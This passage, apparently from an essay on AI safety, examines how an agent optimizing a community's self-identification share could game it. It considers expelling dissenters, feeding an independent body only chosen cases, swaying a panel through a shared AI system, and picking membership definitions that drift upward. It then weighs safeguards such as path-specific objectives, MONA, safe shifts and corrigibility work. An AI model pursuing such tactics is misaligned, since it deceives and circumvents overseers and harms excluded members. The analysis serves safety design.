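Another approach is to judge each action separately. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a policy unambiguously desirable if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The corresponding rule for a culture would allow an action only if it didn't lower the share under any listed boundary. Suppose the list contains the current roll and the original cohort. Expelling the 150 dissenters raises the share on the current roll and leaves the share in the original cohort at 70%, so the rule allows it. Admitting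 the 100 adult children of women who married out, 60 of whom say yes, lowers the share on the current roll to 69.1%, so the rule forbids it.

Letting people judge the action by their own interests would allow the dissenters to veto the purge, but it would also allow anyone else to veto any action. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their setting, where doing nothing may be the only policy acceptable under everyone's preferences.

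### An independent membership body

The community could transfer the roll from the agent to a body with its own staff and an appeals panel, much as Finland has added an independent board for disputes over the Sámi roll. The body would not see the survey answers, and its budget would not depend on the affirmation share.

An optimizer could still influence which cases reach the body. Suppose the community's rules have long allowed the removal of anyone who has lived elsewhere for five years, though nobody has enforced this. The rule covers 250 members, of whom 125 say yes. The optimizer reports only the other 125. The body checks their addresses, correctly removes all of them and rejects their appeals, and the share rises to 80%. If the body had reviewed all 250, the share would have been 76.7%. A body that decides every case correctly can therefore still help an optimizer pass the test, unless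 it also chooses its own cases.

Appeals help only if people use them. Let p be the fraction of wrongly removed members who appeal and c the fraction of those appeals that succeed. To keep 125 people off the roll, the agent must remove:

125 ÷ (1 − p × c)

If a third of those removed appeal and 90% of them win, this takes 179 removals, which is possible because 300 people don't say yes. If everyone appeals, it takes 1,250, more than the whole community. Telling people promptly that they have lost their membership may therefore protect them more than improving an already good panel would. Appeals do much less against the admission of compliant converts, since the newcomers are content. Existing members would need a right to challenge admissions, and a faction could use that right to harass hybrid families.

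The agent might also draft the body's guidelines, summarise its files or recommend its members. On a panel of seven it would need to influence only four people. If they all used the same AI system for research, influencing that system might be enough. Auditors could use the four questions about a boundary change here, especially whether the body would have made the same decision without the measure. But they would need records that the agent hadn't written.

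### Giving no credit for changes to the roll

All of these safeguards leave the agent with a motive to get round them. Designers could try to remove the motive instead. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect an agent's action to the things it affects and then to its score. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if some path runs from the action through that variable to the score. For the affirmation share there are two main paths:

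action → answers → share

action → roll → share

A path-specific objective gives the agent credit along some paths but not others. To cut the path through the roll, the designer scores an action using the answers people would give after it, but the roll that would have existed under a default action:

credited share = share of yes answers after the action, among the people who would have been on the roll under the default action

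If the agent expels the dissenters, the default roll still contains all 1,000 people and the credited share is 70%. If it puts on a festival that wins over 20 dissenters, the credited share rises to 72%. The agent gets no credit for converts who were not on the roll. The method also covers certified spokespeople if the designer defines the roll as everyone whose answers count toward the measure.

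The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent that calculates its score as if the person were still on the path sees no advantage in pushing and goes the long way. But if an occasional random action knocks the person into the river, the agent takes the short way. A preservation agent with this kind of objective wouldn't start a purge, but it also wouldn't try to reverse someone else's.

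Designers can choose the default roll by freezing it at its starting point, forecasting how it usually changes, or simulating how it would change under a policy they trust. Freezing it gives the original cohort again. The other two methods allow for births and deaths, but somebody has to make the forecast or choose the policy. The designers also need to know what expelled people would say now, and according to the paper, experiments generally can't identify effects over more than one time step without further assumptions.

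Removing an incentive is safe only if the agent is unlikely to do much harm by accident, a property the paper calls stability. Suppose the agent moves the ceremonies to a hall in the city because most members prefer it, and 60 older members who can't travel let their registrations lapse. The agent gains nothing from their departure but has no reason to prevent it.

Cutting the path through the roll also fails to protect members' opinions. If an agent announces that it will expel anyone who says no, frightened people may say yes while still on the roll, and the agent gets credit for their answers. Designers could cut the path through the answers as well, but the share depends only on the roll and the answers, so the agent would then have no reason to do anything. The designers would have to reward it for something else, such as the number of language classes it ran.

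*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that removes an agent's incentive to control later states, instead of its incentive to control a chosen variable. At each step, the agent optimizes only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its action. The paper proves that an agent trained this way, unlike an ordinary one, has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step. If the community measured self-identification every December, such an agent would have no reason to expel people in June to raise December's score. It might still expel them in December, and an overseer who badly wanted the community to pass might approve the June expulsions.

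### Safe shifts

Designers can also penalise an agent for moving people too far from where they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues proposed this for recommender systems in 2022. Since it is hard to say which preference changes are good, they listed a few they were willing to trust, called safe shifts, and measured how far other changes departed from them. One option was no change at all. Another was how users' preferences would develop under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

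The penalised recommender optimised a combined score of how engaging its choices were under users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. In a simulation where the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed, an ordinary long-term recommender scored 7.49, −0.08 and −1.09 on the three measures. The penalised one scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, so it was less engaging under current preferences but kept users much closer to the trusted paths. It also did better when the researchers trained it on a learned model of the users. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had deliberately given the recommender an incentive to manipulate them.

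The idea carries over to membership only partly. Suppose the community adds up three affirmation shares, for the current roll, the original roll and the roll that would have developed naturally, and the last two are the same 1,000 people. Expelling the 150 dissenters adds 12.4 points to the first share and nothing to the others. Persuading 41 people adds about the same total, because it raises each share by 4.1 points. If only the current roll counted, it would take about 124 persuasions to match the expulsions. Including the other two shares therefore makes expulsion less attractive, but an agent would still prefer it if expelling someone took less than about 27% of the effort of persuading someone.

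A random baseline is easy to imagine for recommendations, but no culture decides membership by lottery. Inaction isn't a neutral baseline either. If members must renew every five years and the agent normally sends the reminders, doing nothing removes a fifth of the roll. Sending everyone a reminder is a fairer baseline, though somebody still has to choose it.

A natural baseline also includes ethnic attrition. If hybrid members would have drifted away, an agent that made them welcome would get less credit for their answers, or even be penalized for changing the membership roll. Carroll and colleagues (2024) object similarly to scoring a system by people's natural preferences, because that means giving up on helping people improve beyond what would have happened anyway. They compare eight objectives for changing preferences and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too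 cautious to be practical.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift preferences relative to a baseline. A similar limit on membership could allow 50 additions or removals beyond those expected. An agent that used all 50 on expulsions would raise the example community's share only to 73.7%. But a community already at 77% would need only 38 expulsions to pass, so the limit gives less protection the closer a community is to passing.

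*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and not others, and that telling them apart requires understanding why the preferences changed. An agent also needs to know why membership changed, because it can't tell from the number of people who left whether a family left happily or after years of insults.

### Indifference and protection

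An agent with no incentive to change the membership roll may still do nothing when a faction forges resignation letters. Research on shutting down AI systems makes the same distinction between not interfering and actively preventing interference. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), one recent definition of the problem requires agents to shut down on request and neither prevent nor cause the request. The original 2015 formulation also called for agents that tend to repair broken safety measures and that preserve their programmers' ability to correct them.

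*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to modify a goal so that an agent accepts updates to it without trying to prevent or cause them, and includes an extension for other agents that the agent creates. An equivalent for membership would be an agent that accepts whatever membership roll the community gives it. The extension would also matter because a preservation agent might delegate maintaining the roll to another program.

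*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety goals, including preserving the off-switch, above the agent's ordinary task, so that no gain on the task can compensate for a loss on a higher goal. A preservation agent could similarly rank the integrity of the membership process above the affirmation share. If it discovered the forged letters, it would report them even if restoring the dissenters made the community fail.

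To protect the process, however, the agent must decide what counts as a breach. An agent that treated every change to the existing roll as damage would have resisted the vote that ended Santa Clara's rule excluding the children of women who married outside the pueblo. The agent should therefore protect the procedure members use to decide, and leave the result to them. That still requires judgement when the procedure is in dispute, as it was when Finland's court and the Sámi Parliament disagreed about who could vote. An agent with authority to settle such disputes would have more influence over membership than it had as a clerk.

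Complete silence has disadvantages too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because an agent might be right to encourage one if its own actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent advising a culture might likewise be right to point out that a membership rule excludes people by mistake. It would be safer for the agent to raise such points in public, where other people can answer them.

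### Three aims in conflict

A good safeguard would let a culture revise its own membership, keep the optimizing agent from influencing membership, and keep one measure comparable over generations. Securing all three is harder than securing any two. A culture that decides its membership without the agent's help can change the boundary so often that its old and new scores mean different things. Fixing membership by descent from the original cohort keeps scores comparable and leaves little for the agent to change, but members can't revise who counts. If members revise the boundary and still want one continuous series, somebody has to work out how the old and new scores relate, and that job often falls to the agent that holds the records.

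| Safeguard | Can the culture revise its membership? | Does it deny the optimizer influence? | Do scores stay comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cohort | Yes, but the measure ignores the revision | Yes over the measure, if the list predates the target | Only until the cohort dies |
| Entry and exit effects | Yes | No, but they expose some of it | Between two dates, for people who stay |
| Worst boundary | Yes, but new members may not raise the score | Only if the optimizer can't edit the list | While the list stays the same |
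| Independent body | Yes | Partly | No |
| Path-specific objective | Yes | No, it removes an incentive | Only with a stable default roll |
| Safe shifts | Within limits | No, they weaken an incentive | Only with a stable baseline |

Keeping separate lists for membership and measurement can ease the conflict. The example community could admit the 100 adult children of women who married out, while statisticians kept surveying the old population as well. On the day of the change, the share would be 70% by the old definition and 69.1% by the new one. If the new share later reached 75%, multiplying it by 70 ÷ 69.1 would give about 76% on the old scale. This assumes that the ratio stays the same after the people it describes have died, which nobody could check.

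An agent could also exploit this linking. Suppose two definitions of membership both give 70% today, but the agent predicts that in twenty years the first will give 80% and the second 65%, because the second includes many young people who are losing interest. The agent recommends the first. Since both definitions give the same figure on the day of the change, the statisticians find no jump to correct.

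Keeping the agent out of membership decisions would prevent that recommendation, but the agent would still influence who belongs. Teaching the language makes it easier for outsiders to marry in, and a better festival may bring back families who had drifted away. An agent that had no effect on future membership could do very little to preserve the culture. The second aim must therefore be weakened to let the agent affect who belongs, but not select people by how they are likely to answer. Even then, none of the safeguards secures all three aims. An independent body that chooses its own cases, combined with a survey of the original cohort and a link at each change of definition, comes closest, but its scores become harder to compare as each generation dies.
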